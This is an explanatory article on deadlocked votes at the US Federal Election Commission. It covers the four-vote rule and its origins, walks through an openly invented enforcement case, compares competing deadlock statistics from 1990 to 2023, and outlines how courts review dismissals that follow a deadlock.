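# Deadlock at the evenly divided Federal Election Commission

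## How the Commission is built and how it votes

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers and enforces campaign finance law in elections for the United States House, Senate and presidency. Six commissioners head it. The agency publishes what candidates and committees raise and spend, pays public money to presidential candidates who accept it, answers questions about what the law allows, writes the detailed rules, and pursues people who break them. Its enforcement is civil, so a case ends in a dismissal, a negotiated settlement or a lawsuit. The Department of Justice prosecutes crimes and does not need the FEC's permission to do so.

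The Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA), which the FEC enforces and which sets its structure, allows no party more than three of the six seats. Under the four-vote rule, at least four commissioners must vote yes before the FEC investigates, sues, makes a rule or gives formal legal advice, even when seats are vacant. Neither Democrats nor Republicans can meet that threshold alone. When a vote ends with neither yes nor no at four, most often at 3–3, the result is a deadlock, which the FEC calls a split vote. Critics say these votes show that the agency cannot do its job, while defenders say they stop one party from using the agency to prosecute the other. Congress built this structure in two steps, in 1974 and 1976, with a Supreme Court decision in between.

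### From Watergate to *Buckley*

When FECA was enacted in 1971, no single body enforced it. Candidates' reports went to the Clerk of the House, the Secretary of the Senate or the Comptroller General, depending on the office sought. *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett 2025), a report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff, traces the FEC's creation in 1974 to controversial fundraising in the presidential campaigns of the 1960s and to the Watergate scandal. As Congress finished the bill creating the agency, some members still disagreed over how to structure it, what powers to give it and how far its enforcement should reach, according to *The Federal Election Commission* (Garrett 2015). The agency opened on April 14, 1975.

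The president, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the Speaker of the House each chose two commissioners. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate also sat on the Commission but had no vote. According to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Federal Election Commission* sections, confirmation required a majority of both chambers, whereas an ordinary presidential appointment goes to the Senate alone. Congressional leaders therefore chose four of the six voting members, and all six needed the approval of the House, whose members the agency was supposed to police.

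This arrangement lasted less than ten months. A presidential candidate, a sitting senator and others sued to challenge the act's limits on contributions and spending, its disclosure rules, its public funding and the FEC itself. On January 30, 1976, the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* that the method of appointing commissioners violated the Constitution's Appointments Clause, under which the president appoints officers of the United States with the Senate's consent. The justices reasoned that someone who sues in the government's name or writes binding rules is such an officer, and that the Speaker of the House has no power to appoint one.

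In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1976), issued on February 16, Gerald Ford warned that the FEC would lose most of its powers within two weeks unless Congress acted, and he sent Congress a bill the same day. Congress took until May to act. Under the enacted law's transition rules (Ford Presidential Library, 1976), from March 23 until properly appointed members took over, the sitting commissioners could exercise only the powers that the ruling had left them. The primaries for the 1976 election went ahead in the meantime.

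In 1976 Congress adopted the obvious fix and let the president appoint all six members. This revived the concern about presidential control that the 1974 scheme had been meant to ease. Alan Cranston, a Democratic senator from California, shared his colleagues' concern and warned that the FEC could become "a tool for harassment by future imperial presidents" who might repeat the abuses of Watergate. Smith (2019), in *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission*, quoted the warning to a House committee as a statement from the time of the agency's creation. Bradley Smith, a former commissioner, chairs the Institute for Free Speech, a group skeptical of most campaign finance regulation, and he was defending the evenly divided design. His footnote, however, cites the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, and the remark fits that year better because Congress was then about to increase the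 president's appointments from two to six.

Negotiators for the two chambers wrote in the House of Representatives' *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) that the bill's purpose was a commission appointed as the Constitution requires. The Senate agreed to their report on May 4 by 62 to 29, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 775* (1976), and the amendments became law on May 11. The same act replaced the FEC's majority voting with the four-vote rule. It therefore gave the president the power to name every commissioner while making it harder for any group of commissioners to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2009) describes this structure as a guard against partisan enforcement.

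### The six seats

Section 30106 of title 52 of the U.S. Code sets the rules on membership. The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them. The statute still lists the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate as nonvoting members, but they no longer sit because a federal appeals court held in 1993 that their presence violated the separation of powers.

The even split between Democrats and Republicans rests partly on a custom among presidents and senators, though people commonly describe it as the law. The law only limits each party to three members, so a president could appoint three members of his own party and three independents who agree with him. Custom prevents this. Congressional leaders of both parties reportedly suggest names for the seats, though Garrett calls the documentation of the practice sparse. He cites December 2005, when Senator Harry Reid, the Democratic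 leader, said he was pleased that the Republican president had acted on his two recommendations. One of Reid's choices, Steven Walther, identified as an independent and often voted with the Democrats. When seats stood empty in 2019, Smith blamed the Senate's minority party for failing to put names forward, which makes sense only if the minority is expected to supply them.

Commissioners serve a single six-year term; before a change in 1997, they could be reappointed. Congress staggered the terms so that two expire on April 30 of every odd-numbered year. The first appointees received terms ending in 1977, 1979 and 1981, with each pair split between parties. However, a commissioner whose term has expired may stay, with full powers, until a successor takes office, and the president does not have to nominate one. The Senate confirmed Walther in June 2008 to a term that ended ten months later,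 and he remained until August 2022. In December 2015, according to Garrett's table of members, five of the six commissioners were serving on expired terms, one of them since 2007.

Holdover service keeps the agency staffed when presidents and senators neglect it. But it also means that a seat can fall vacant at almost any time, because a commissioner serving past the end of a term can leave for a better job. The two sections of the Code on the FEC's membership and powers contain nothing on removal. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub, then the chair, and she and a group of Democratic senators disputed his power to do so.

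The commissioners elect one of their members as chair for a year. A member may be chair only once during a term on the Commission, and the vice chair must come from a different party. The chair presides over meetings and can sign subpoenas, but has only one vote and cannot break a tie.

The statute's other qualifications are loose. Commissioners must have "experience, integrity, impartiality, and good judgment", may not hold another federal office when appointed, and must give up any outside business within 90 days. Most have been congressional staff, political professionals or election lawyers, so they usually join with inside knowledge of one party's campaigns.

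### What takes four votes

Section 30106 has a general rule and an exception to it. In general the commissioners decide by "a majority vote of the members". For a specified set of powers, most of them in section 30107, at least four must vote yes. Those powers are:

- to start a civil suit, to appeal, or to defend a suit that a dissatisfied complainant has brought against the FEC;
- to issue an advisory opinion, a written answer to someone who asks whether a planned activity is lawful;
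- to make, amend or repeal rules, and to prescribe forms;
- to conduct investigations and hearings, to encourage voluntary compliance, and to report apparent violations to law enforcement;
- to act under the two chapters of the tax code that finance presidential campaigns.

Section 30109, on enforcement, also requires four votes at particular points in a case. Approving audits takes four votes as well, according to Garrett's *Federal Election Commission* (2023), an earlier edition of his report on the agency's membership.

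An ordinary majority can decide little of consequence. As the statute is worded, such a majority is enough for the FEC to demand sworn written answers, administer oaths, issue subpoenas and order depositions, but these powers are useful mainly in an investigation, which needs four votes to begin. The statute also forbids commissioners to delegate their votes or any decision-making authority.

The FEC needs four votes even to defend itself in court when a complainant sues over how it handled a case. Three commissioners who think the complainant is right, or who want a judge to rule against their colleagues, can block a defense by declining to vote for it.

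### One complaint, from beginning to end

Suppose Ruth Kessler, a retired accountant in Ohio, comes to believe that a group called Ohio Futures spent $300,000 on advertisements for a House candidate and never registered with the FEC as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors. Kessler and the group are invented, but a 2009 Congressional Research Service study lists at least three sets of real cases between October 2008 and February 2009 in which commissioners split 3–3 over whether a group should have registered.

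Kessler writes her complaint, swears to it before a notary and sends it in. From here, as the FEC describes the process to the public, the Office of General Counsel, the agency's legal staff, checks that the complaint alleges something within the FEC's jurisdiction. It becomes a Matter Under Review (MUR) with a number of its own. Within five days the staff send a copy to Ohio Futures, which has 15 days to explain why the FEC should take no action. No commissioner has voted yet. Kessler may talk about her complaint as much as she likes, but the FEC must keep its own handling of the case confidential, and she will learn the outcome only when the whole matter is over. (Cases can also begin without a complainant, through a referral from another agency, a finding by the FEC's own auditors, or a group's confession.)

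The staff then rank the case against others. Late reports go to a program of fixed fines, and simple disputes may go to a separate negotiation program. The staff recommend dismissing weak cases. Ohio Futures has spent enough money, on a question contested enough, that an enforcement attorney takes the case and writes a First General Counsel's Report, with a recommendation that the commissioners don't have to follow. In most of the deadlocked cases in the 2009 study, the Democrats voted for the enforcement that the General Counsel had recommended and the Republicans voted against it, but in some the Democrats wanted to go further than the General Counsel.

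The Commission first votes on whether there is "reason to believe" that Ohio Futures has broken the law or is about to. This finding takes four votes and is much weaker than a verdict. *Policy Statement Concerning Enforcement Procedures* (Trainor, Dickerson and Lindenbaum, 2025), by two Republican commissioners and one Democrat, explains that in practice it means the matter deserves either an investigation or a negotiated settlement. The commissioners used to have more options at this point, including several kinds of dismissal, a cautionary letter, and closing the file without further action. Under a policy that the Federal Register published in 2024, they generally choose between finding reason to believe and dismissing.

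If the vote is 3–3, the motion fails (Moore 2025) and the Commission does not investigate Ohio Futures. The case stays open until the commissioners vote to close the file. The legal effect of the failed vote, and what Kessler can do about it in court, depend on the reasons that the commissioners who voted no give.

Suppose instead that one Republican joins the three Democrats. The FEC notifies Ohio Futures and sends it a factual and legal analysis explaining the finding. Staff can now require sworn answers, subpoena bank records and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce these demands. The parties can instead skip most of this investigation and negotiate at once, usually for no more than 60 days. A settlement, which the FEC calls a conciliation agreement, typically contains an account of the facts, an admission by the group, a promise about future conduct and a civil penalty. Under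 the *Conciliation* rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the agreement binds neither side until both the group and the General Counsel have signed it, and the General Counsel needs the approval of four commissioners to sign.

A deadlock on that vote can block an agreement. In a case about the November Fund, a political group active in the 2004 campaign, a deadlock led the FEC to reject a signed agreement. In another, about the congressional candidate Arjinderpal Sekhon, a deadlock forced the agency to refund a penalty it had already received by check.

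If Ohio Futures will not settle, the General Counsel writes a brief on the facts and the law that recommends whether to find "probable cause to believe" that a violation occurred. The group has 15 days to answer and may ask to argue its side before the commissioners in person. The commissioners then vote, and finding probable cause takes four votes. If they find it, the staff must try to negotiate a settlement for at least 30 days, or at least 15 if the finding comes within 45 days of an election. Any agreement also needs the approval of four commissioners. The commissioners may sue in federal district court only if those talks fail, and that takes four votes too. Outside its program for late reports, the FEC cannot impose a penalty unless the group agrees to pay or a court orders it.

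So a case that runs its full length needs four votes three times, to find reason to believe, to find probable cause and to file a lawsuit. A case that settles early needs them twice. The commissioners who oppose a case have to vote together only once to stop it, and they can do so at the first vote, before anyone has gathered evidence beyond the complaint, the reply and the public record. A five-year statute of limitations keeps running during this process.

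Ohio Futures may be innocent, and in an investigation it would have to pay lawyers and disclose its private papers to a government agency whose members owe their appointments to politicians. For the group, each vote in the sequence is a safeguard, because the other party's three commissioners need at least one more commissioner to agree that the case deserves to continue.

### On paper and in closed session

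Commissioners can vote without meeting. The General Counsel's recommendation in a MUR first circulates among their offices, and each commissioner approves or objects. If all approve and nobody asks for a discussion, the recommendation passes "on tally", as Smith explains, and the case never reaches a meeting. An objection generally puts the matter on the agenda, unless the commissioner objects only "for the record". *Proposed Amendment to Directive 17* (Stevenson, Noti and Calvert, 2016), a memo by the FEC's own lawyers, asked the commissioners to settle how to certify a tally vote that fails without a meeting because fewer than four have approved and all the rest have objected for the record.

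Contested cases go to an executive session, which is closed to the public because enforcement stays confidential until a case is over. Under the FEC's *Directive 17*, papers for the session are normally due a week ahead, and the commissioners vote on whether to accept late ones. Trainor and colleagues wrote that commissioners often arrive unsure how they will vote and open to their colleagues' arguments, which suggests that the discussion matters. They had a reason to stress this, because they were resisting the idea that commissioners must have written explanations ready when they vote. Still, the two Republicans and the Democrat who signed the statement agreed on the description.

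Tally votes make disagreement among commissioners harder to measure. The cases that pass on tally are the easy ones, so looking only at executive sessions overstates how often the commissioners disagree.

### The arithmetic

With all six seats filled, the four-vote rule requires only an ordinary majority. The rule is stricter than that when a seat is empty or a commissioner steps aside from a case, because four votes are still required. An absence or an abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

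| Commissioners in office | Simple majority of those in office | Yes votes required under the four-vote rule | Fewest commissioners who can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | No action possible |

With three Democrats and three Republicans, either party can act if it persuades one member of the other, and either can block action by staying united. Commissioners have crossed party lines since the agency began, though those who do may have to answer to the people who got them the job. Neil Staebler, one of the original six commissioners, was a former chairman of the Michigan Democratic Party. Muller, who interviewed him, recounts in *Reflections on the Election Commission* that Staebler cast the deciding vote for an opinion in favor of the Sun Oil Company's political action committee, and that the labor movement, a major supporter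 of his party, held it against him.

When the Commission has five members, split three to two, the larger party still needs one vote from the smaller party to act, while the smaller party needs two from the larger. A vacancy therefore makes it harder for the party missing a member to act, though that party can still block action if both of its members vote together.

When only four commissioners are in office, all of them must agree, so one commissioner of either party can stop an investigation, a rule or a settlement. The FEC had four members for a year and a half after Lee Goodman resigned in February 2018, until Matthew Petersen's departure at the end of August 2019 left it with three. It was back at four early in 2025, after Sean Cooksey had resigned and Trump had dismissed Weintraub. It fell to three again on April 30, 2025, when Allen Dickerson left at the end of his term. Because the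 FEC's main powers require four votes, it needs a quorum of four commissioners to use them.

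## What counts as a deadlock, and how often it happens

In September 2016, the three Republican commissioners wrote to NBC News that a bipartisan majority had agreed in 86% of the 394 votes the Commission had certified so far that year, which leaves 14% without such a majority. Five months later, Democratic commissioner Ann Ravel put the share of deadlocked votes for 2016 at 30%. Her paper, *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (Ravel, 2017), also reported that 37.5% of the enforcement cases closed that year contained at least one deadlock, and that 12.5% closed because of one. All four figures can be right, because people who quote a deadlock rate define deadlock differently, count either votes or cases, and divide by different totals.

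### Five definitions

The published counts use at least five meanings of the word:

- a vote that gets fewer than four yeses;
- a vote in which neither yes nor no reaches four, the FEC's split vote;
- a case with at least one split vote;
- a case in which every vote on the substance was split, so that the commissioners agreed on nothing except closing the file;
- a case that a deadlock brought to an end.

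The first two definitions give different results when four or more commissioners vote no. In a case about the campaign committee Pingree for Congress, a motion to dismiss failed 1–5. The commissioners then unanimously found reason to believe and probable cause, and the committee signed an agreement that included a substantial penalty. The case counts as a deadlock if the test is four yes votes, even though five of the six commissioners agreed from the start. Ravel defines a deadlock as "anything other than four affirmative votes", and a House committee used the same test when it questioned the FEC in 2023. The Congressional Research Service does not count a motion as deadlocked if four commissioners voted it down.

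Votes of 3–2 and 3–1 fail just as a 3–3 vote does, and nobody seriously disputes counting them as deadlocks. Smith counted them that way in his 2019 testimony, even though he was defending the agency.

The last three definitions classify whole cases, and a case can meet some of them but not others. The Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit group, spent $4.77 million on political advertisements in 2010. The commissioners deadlocked over whether it should have registered as a political committee, but they voted unanimously to investigate whether it had failed to report its spending. After the investigation they deadlocked again on registration, then on opening settlement talks, and the group paid nothing. By Ravel's account, deadlock killed the case, but it would not count as a case with nothing but deadlocks because of the one unanimous vote.

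Counting votes is also a problem because the number of votes in a case depends on how commissioners frame their motions. In the American Future Fund case, the Congressional Research Service found a single 3–3 vote on a motion with six separate elements. By contrast, Democrats made more than ten motions over almost four years to investigate five complaints that limited liability companies had hidden the names of political donors, and every motion deadlocked. Most cases also include some votes that pass easily, so deadlocks usually make up a smaller share of votes than of cases.

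Commissioners can also fail to agree without a failed vote. In June 2009 it became clear that no draft answer to a request from Senator John Kerry's side would get four votes. The commissioners voted 5–0 to have the staff send a letter explaining that they could not agree. The Congressional Research Service counted this as a deadlock, though it acknowledged that arguably none took place. It suspected that commissioners also put off voting on a rule until four of them support it, which might explain why none of the four rulemakings in its study deadlocked.

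### Cases closed between April 2019 and April 2023

The FEC does not regularly publish deadlock figures. Garrett noted in 2015 that it had apparently issued no official summary since 2009. Most later numbers therefore come from outside researchers, individual commissioners, or answers to Congress. FEC staff compiled the most detailed set from the agency's vote and case databases after the House Administration Committee asked in 2023 how many cases had deadlocked. The committee received the figures in *Supplemental Responses*, with a commentary by three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor.

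The staff identified 451 cases that the commissioners had considered in executive session after April 1, 2019 and closed by May 1, 2023. Of these, 289 (64%) had at least one split vote. In 64 of those cases (14% of the 451), every vote was split except the vote to close the file. The other 225 had both a deadlock and a decision with four votes. The remaining 162 cases had no deadlock in executive session. If the staff had also counted motions that four or more commissioners voted down, as the committee's wording implied, the 289 would have risen to 313, or 69%.

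| Period | Cases in executive session | With at least one deadlock | With nothing but deadlocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–December 2019 | 85 | 72 (85%) | 20 (24%) |
| 2020 | 11 | 8 (73%) | 3 (27%) |
| 2021 | 200 | 137 (69%) | 28 (14%) |
| 2022 | 173 | 101 (58%) | 22 (13%) |
| January–April 2023 | 22 | 11 (50%) | 1 (5%) |
| Whole period | 451 | 289 (64%) | 64 (14%) |

The yearly rows add up to more than the total because a case that came up in two years appears in both. (The commissioners' document gives 60% for 2022, but 101 of 173 is 58%.) The first two rows need care because the Commission had no quorum for the last four months of 2019 and most of 2020. From April to August 2019 it had only four members, so the 85% for that year mostly measures how often four people disagreed at least once in a case. In 2021 and 2022, with six commissioners again, the share was lower but still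 well above half.

Cooksey and colleagues argued that both headline percentages are exaggerated, for two reasons. The first is that commissioners often propose a motion they know will fail, to record their preferred outcome or test support for it, before settling on something four of them can accept. This is a good objection to reading 64% as a failure rate, since 225 of those cases did produce some decision. It is much weaker against the 14%, where no decision on the substance followed.

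Their second reason is that the count leaves out the 168 cases that the commissioners decided by tally vote, often unanimously. Adding these brings the total to 619 and lowers the two shares to 46.7% and 10.3%. Caroline Hunter, another Republican commissioner, had made the same complaint to a House committee, calling a count confined to executive sessions "skewed" (Hunter 2019).

They are right about the denominator if the question is how often enforcement cases deadlock, because a case that passes on tally is still an enforcement case. The 64% is a narrower measure of how often commissioners fail to agree on some motion once they have met to debate a case. Neither version includes cases that were still open in May 2023, so both omit any case that had deadlocked but whose file the commissioners had not voted to close. Counting those cases may raise the rate.

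### The same question, asked in 2019

The committee had put nearly the same questions to the FEC four years earlier, so the two periods can be compared on equal terms. Petersen and Hunter, the two Republican commissioners in 2019, reported that 269 (50.6%) of the 531 cases considered in executive session and closed between January 2012 and March 2019 had at least one split vote. Adding 308 tally cases lowers the share to 32.1% of 839. Weintraub (2019), the Democratic chair, reported separately in *Supplementary Responses* that 16% of the cases in executive session deadlocked entirely.

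Between the two periods, the share of executive-session cases with at least one deadlock rose from 50.6% to 64%, or from 32.1% to 46.7% with tally cases included. The share with nothing but deadlocks hardly changed, going from 16% to 14% of executive-session cases and from roughly 10% to 10.3% of all cases. The 10% is an estimate that applies Weintraub's 16% to Petersen and Hunter's 531 cases.

That second finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because commissioners may have kept a case out of the last column by agreeing to drop it. Weintraub wrote that majorities to dismiss complaints against people who have not broken the law are good "but hardly noteworthy", and that the FEC was failing to find majorities against people who have. A case also stays out of the last column if three commissioners want to pursue a serious charge, lose 3–3, and then accept a minor charge instead. Ravel thought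 this happened often, and none of the counts separate such cases from real compromises.

### Where the early figure comes from

Most claims about deadlock before 2008 come, directly or indirectly, from one data set. Michael Franz, a political scientist at Bowdoin College, coded the 747 completed cases that the FEC had posted on its website by the summer of 2006, most of them about the elections of 1996 to 2004. He found that 32 of the 1,342 votes taken by a six-member Commission ended 3–3 (2.4%). In *The Devil We Know?* (2009), he concluded that the Commission "almost never deadlocked".

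His tables support several other figures. Adding the twelve 3–2 and 2–3 votes raises the share to 3.3%. The Commission had only five members for about three years of the period, and six of the 138 votes from those stretches were 3–2 or 3–1. Including all 138 gives 50 deadlocks in 1,480 votes, or 3.4%. Counting every vote with fewer than four yeses as a deadlock gives 5%. By case, 38 of the 747 (5.1%) had at least one failed vote. The Congressional Research Service cites 4.6% of cases. Franz supplied that number by e-mail in September 2009, and it differs slightly from the one his article implies.

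Other early claims are harder to interpret. Roll Call's *FEC Far From an Irretrievable Disaster* (2008), a rebuttal to a critic of the agency, put split votes at under 1% of all enforcement cases. That is close to the share of enforcement votes in some of those years but far below Franz's share of cases. Rates of 1% to 3% for the decade to 2007 are shares of votes, and the corresponding share of cases is about 5%.

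Franz also found that 19 of the 32 ties split along party lines, while in the other 13 at least one commissioner from each party voted against their party's side. All 24 deadlocked cases that the Congressional Research Service examined for July 2008 to June 2009 split along party lines. The two studies count different units and cover periods of different lengths, but these differences are unlikely to explain the contrast.

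### The rise after 2007

Those 24 cases were 13.1% of the 183 Matters Under Review closed in that year. The Congressional Research Service counted a case as deadlocked only if the deadlock essentially halted action on it. Franz had counted any case with a failed vote, so comparing his 5% with this 13.1% probably understates the change. The share falls to 5.9% if the total also includes 162 late-filing fines and 62 negotiated disputes, none of which deadlocked.

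Two published series give yearly figures from before and after 2008. The longer one comes from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter campaign finance enforcement. Holman and Winchester's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* (2020) counts split votes on proposed enforcement actions from 2003 to 2019. From 2003 to 2007, 39 of 3,634 votes split, about 1%. The share jumped to 10% in 2008 and stayed at or above that level through 2019. It reached 22.5% in 2013, dropped to 11.4% in 2014, and then climbed from about 20% in 2015 to 34.2% in 2019.

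Part of this climb comes from a fall in the total number of votes. The commissioners cast an average of 727 enforcement votes a year in 2003–2007 and only about 244 a year in 2009–2019. Deadlocks rose sevenfold, from about 8 a year to about 56, while their share of votes rose more than twentyfold. Had the commissioners kept voting as often as before, 56 deadlocks a year would have been less than 8% of votes. The fall in votes may itself be a result of disagreement or of fewer complaints, and the vote counts alone are not enough to tell which.

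Deadlocks also became more common on audits, where commissioners split on 6 of 301 votes in 2003–2007 and 46 of 135 in 2011–2019. Advisory opinions already deadlocked about 13% of the time in the earlier years, and the share roughly doubled to 27% after 2007, with an unusual spike in 2012, when 27 of 52 votes split. Votes on rules were few, and the share that split varied widely: 24% in 2006, none in 2012 and 7 of 10 in 2015. The shift from rare to frequent deadlock therefore occurred in enforcement and audits, where commissioners had once agreed most.

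The other series, which Ravel's office built from the certified votes in each closed case, covers 2006 to 2016. The office counted every vote as substantive except votes to close the file. Deadlocks made up 2.9% of substantive votes in cases closed in 2006, averaged 9.6% through 2012, then rose to 26.2% in 2013 and to just over 30% in 2016. The share of cases that closed because of a deadlock rose from zero in 2006 to 12.5% in 2016. Since the office filed each vote under the year its case closed, a deadlock from 2011 may appear under 2013, so this series gives only a rough date for the second jump. Both series show an increase around 2008 and a larger one in the following decade. The first increase coincides with the arrival of four new commissioners in July 2008, after six months without a quorum.

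In Holman and Winchester's series, the share of split votes was above 20% in six of the seven years from 2013 to 2019. Some of those votes were 3–2 or 3–1, so they were not strictly ties, but they had the same effect. Defenders of the agency have described this record as a handful of bad years. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, puts ties at typically less than 5% of substantive votes, rarely rising to between 20% and 30%. That is fair for the years before 2008, but not for 2013 to 2019.

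### The two figures for 2016

The gap between the Republicans' 14% and Ravel's 30% shows how much the deadlock rate depends on which votes are counted. Ravel objected that the 394 votes her colleagues counted included 20 approvals of meeting minutes, dozens of decisions on staff salaries and promotions, and more than 50 routine votes on late-filing fines. Fourteen percent of 394 is about 55 deadlocked votes. Excluding only the minutes and fines raises the share to 17%, and excluding the personnel votes as well would raise it to perhaps 20%.

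So her objection accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest probably comes from how she counted votes. She excluded votes to close the file, which nearly always pass, and she included votes from earlier years in any case that closed in 2016. Her figure for that year therefore includes all the failed motions about limited liability companies, which were spread over almost four years. Holman and Winchester used a third method and got 26% for 2016, which is much closer to Ravel's result than to her colleagues'.

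Petersen and Hunter defended the broad approach in 2019, writing that a fair analysis must consider "the total universe of votes". They had a reasonable case for including cases settled by tally vote and the thousands that go through the fines program, which are part of the agency's work. But a vote to approve the minutes has no bearing on enforcement, and including such votes makes the deadlock rate look low even when the commissioners disagree sharply about the law.

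### Which comparisons hold

| Period | Share | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly the 1996–2004 elections | 2.4% | six-member votes that ended 3–3 | Franz |
| Mostly the 1996–2004 elections | 5.1% | cases with at least one failed vote | Franz |
| 2003–2007 | 1% | enforcement votes that were split | Holman and Winchester |
| 2006 | 4.2% | closed cases with at least one deadlock | Ravel |
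| July 2008–June 2009 | 13.1% | closed cases that a deadlock halted | Congressional Research Service |
| 2014 | 24.4% | closed cases with at least one deadlock | Garrett |
| 2016 | 14% | all certified votes to September without a bipartisan majority | Republican commissioners, in Ravel |
| 2016 | 30% | deadlocks among substantive votes in closed cases | Ravel |
| 2016 | 37.5% | closed cases with at least one deadlock | Ravel |
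| January 2012–March 2019 | 32.1% | closed cases with at least one deadlock, tally cases included | Petersen and Hunter |
| April 2019–April 2023 | 46.7% | closed cases with at least one deadlock, tally cases included | Cooksey and colleagues |
| April 2019–April 2023 | 10.3% | closed cases with nothing but deadlocks, tally cases included | Cooksey and colleagues |

Some popular comparisons of deadlock rates use figures that define deadlock differently. Franz's 2.4% is the share of votes that tied, while the 64% for 2019–2023 is the share of contested cases with any deadlock, so most of the gap comes from the change of definition. Some of the rise from 13% to 24.4% between the two Congressional Research Service studies, which Ravel described as a near doubling, also comes from a looser definition. The earlier study counted a case only if deadlock stopped it, while Garrett's 2014 study counted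 any case with at least one deadlocked vote.

The soundest comparison is between the two sets of answers to Congress, because the questions, the definition and the agency's records were the same. Vacancies still complicate it, because the stretch with only four members, which ended in August 2019, falls partly in each period.

The share of closed cases with at least one deadlock can also reasonably be compared across years, though different people produced the figures. It rose from about 5% in the early data to 24.4% in 2014 (Garrett), 37.5% in 2016 (Ravel) and 46.7% in 2019–2023. Ravel's broad wording may have included a few motions that four commissioners voted down, which would change her figure by a few points. As a check from the other side of the dispute, the Republican commissioners' own average for 2012 to early 2019 was 32.1%, between the 2014 and 2016 figures.

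The share of cases with a deadlock rose from about one in twenty to nearly one in two during these years, though the four-vote rule did not change. The rule makes deadlocks possible, but something else must have made them more common, whether a change in the people appointed, the cases, the law in dispute or the number of seats filled.

### Who votes with whom

*Federal Election Commission Divided*, one of two Bowdoin College analyses of the commissioners, uses more than 5,000 votes since 1990 to estimate an "ideal point" for each commissioner, a position on a scale based on how often each one votes with each of the others. It finds that partisan conflict has come to characterize the voting and that deadlocks have been "skyrocketing in recent years", but cautions that ideology may not explain all of this.

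*Partisan Trends in the Federal Election Commission* is a one-page summary of a student project by Nicholas Foley, supervised by Franz. Foley copied commissioners' votes from 1990 to 2021 out of the FEC's database and used statistical software to scale them by similarity. He found that the commissioners then serving voted with their own party more consistently than their predecessors had, and that Republicans did so far more often than Democrats. NBC News had found a smaller gap in the same direction in votes on whether to investigate. In cases closed since 2015, Republicans voted as a bloc 98% of the time, and the other three commissioners did so 87% of the time.

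Foley's summary is weak evidence of how often the commission deadlocks. It contains no rates, most of the work concerned votes on regulations, and the party comparison uses only votes that were not unanimous. He also writes that 3–3 is the most common result in enforcement cases, advisory opinions and rules. This cannot be true of all votes, since more than half of the six-member votes in Franz's data were 6–0 and the Republican commissioners counted 78% of the votes in 2016 as unanimous. It could be true of the votes on which commissioners disagreed. The project also tracks party loyalty over a longer period, and its findings on that agree with the larger study.

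### After April 2023

The pattern already looked different in the first four months of 2023. The FEC's data for that period include 22 cases, of which 11 had a split vote and only one had nothing but split votes. In another nine, at least four commissioners voted down a motion. Counting every case with a vote that fell short of four yeses therefore gives 20 of 22, or 91%, while the FEC's definition gives 50%. The sample is small, but it is what one would expect if a four-vote majority had formed and was rejecting other commissioners' motions.

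AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024), a reposted news report, describes a new bloc of three Republicans and one Democrat that by mid-2024 was voting together to loosen limits on how politicians, parties and outside groups raise and spend money. That suggests fewer deadlocks on at least some questions, but the report gives no rate, and no published count comparable to the earlier ones appears to cover May 2023 to April 2025. The Commission lost its quorum on May 1, 2025, so there is no deadlock rate to measure after that date (IVN, *Partisan Gridlock and the FEC*, 2025).

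## What a failed vote does to a case, and when courts can step in

When a reason-to-believe vote fails 3–3, as the one on Ohio Futures did, by default no investigation begins. The case stays open, though, because under the FEC's practice a motion to dismiss a complaint also takes four votes, so the same 3–3 split defeats it. FEC regulations therefore provide for a further step, a vote to close the file.

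That vote usually passes, because commissioners who wanted to enforce the law often join those who did not. Judges Rao and Pillard (2024) describe a typical sequence in *End Citizens United PAC v. Federal Election Commission and New Republican PAC*. End Citizens United, a left-leaning political committee, filed a complaint about Rick Scott, who ran for the Senate in Florida in 2018. It alleged that Scott was already a candidate while he chaired New Republican, a super PAC (a committee that may raise unlimited sums if it spends them independently of candidates). If so, he had registered his campaign too late, and he and the super PAC had raised money outside the legal limits. The commissioners voted on the complaint in 2021 as follows.

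| Motion | Vote |
| --- | --- |
| Find reason to believe that Scott and his campaign filed their paperwork late | 3–3 |
| Dismiss the late-filing charges as a matter of discretion | 3–3 |
| Find no reason to believe that New Republican broke the fundraising limits | 3–3 |
| Dismiss the fundraising charge against Scott | 3–3 |
| Close the file | 5–1 |

Every motion on the substance failed, whichever side it favored, and then five of the six commissioners voted to end the case. In a March 2022 statement, Weintraub gave several reasons why a commissioner who has lost might vote this way. The commissioner may want the record to become public, the accused to know that the case is over, or the colleagues who voted no to explain themselves. The commissioner may also hope that the complainant will sue the FEC and win.

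### Whose reasons the courts review

Weintraub's last reason depends on an unusual feature of FECA. Courts normally don't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, but FECA lets a complainant such as Ruth Kessler ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to declare that the dismissal of her complaint was "contrary to law". Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the capital, which has therefore written most of the law on FEC deadlocks.

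Since *Orloski v. FEC* (1986), the D.C. Circuit has found a dismissal contrary to law if the FEC relied on an impermissible reading of FECA, or if it read the statute permissibly but reached an arbitrary result. Both tests require the judge to know why the FEC dismissed the complaint. After a deadlock, the Commission as a body has no reason for the dismissal, because its members split three to three.

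In *Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee v. FEC* (1987), Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that courts could review a dismissal that followed a deadlock just as they could review a unanimous one. The commissioners who had voted against enforcement would have to state their reasons so that a judge could examine them. In *FEC v. National Republican Senatorial Committee* (1992), the same court treated those commissioners, whom lawyers now call the controlling commissioners, as a controlling group whose reasons stand for the agency's own.

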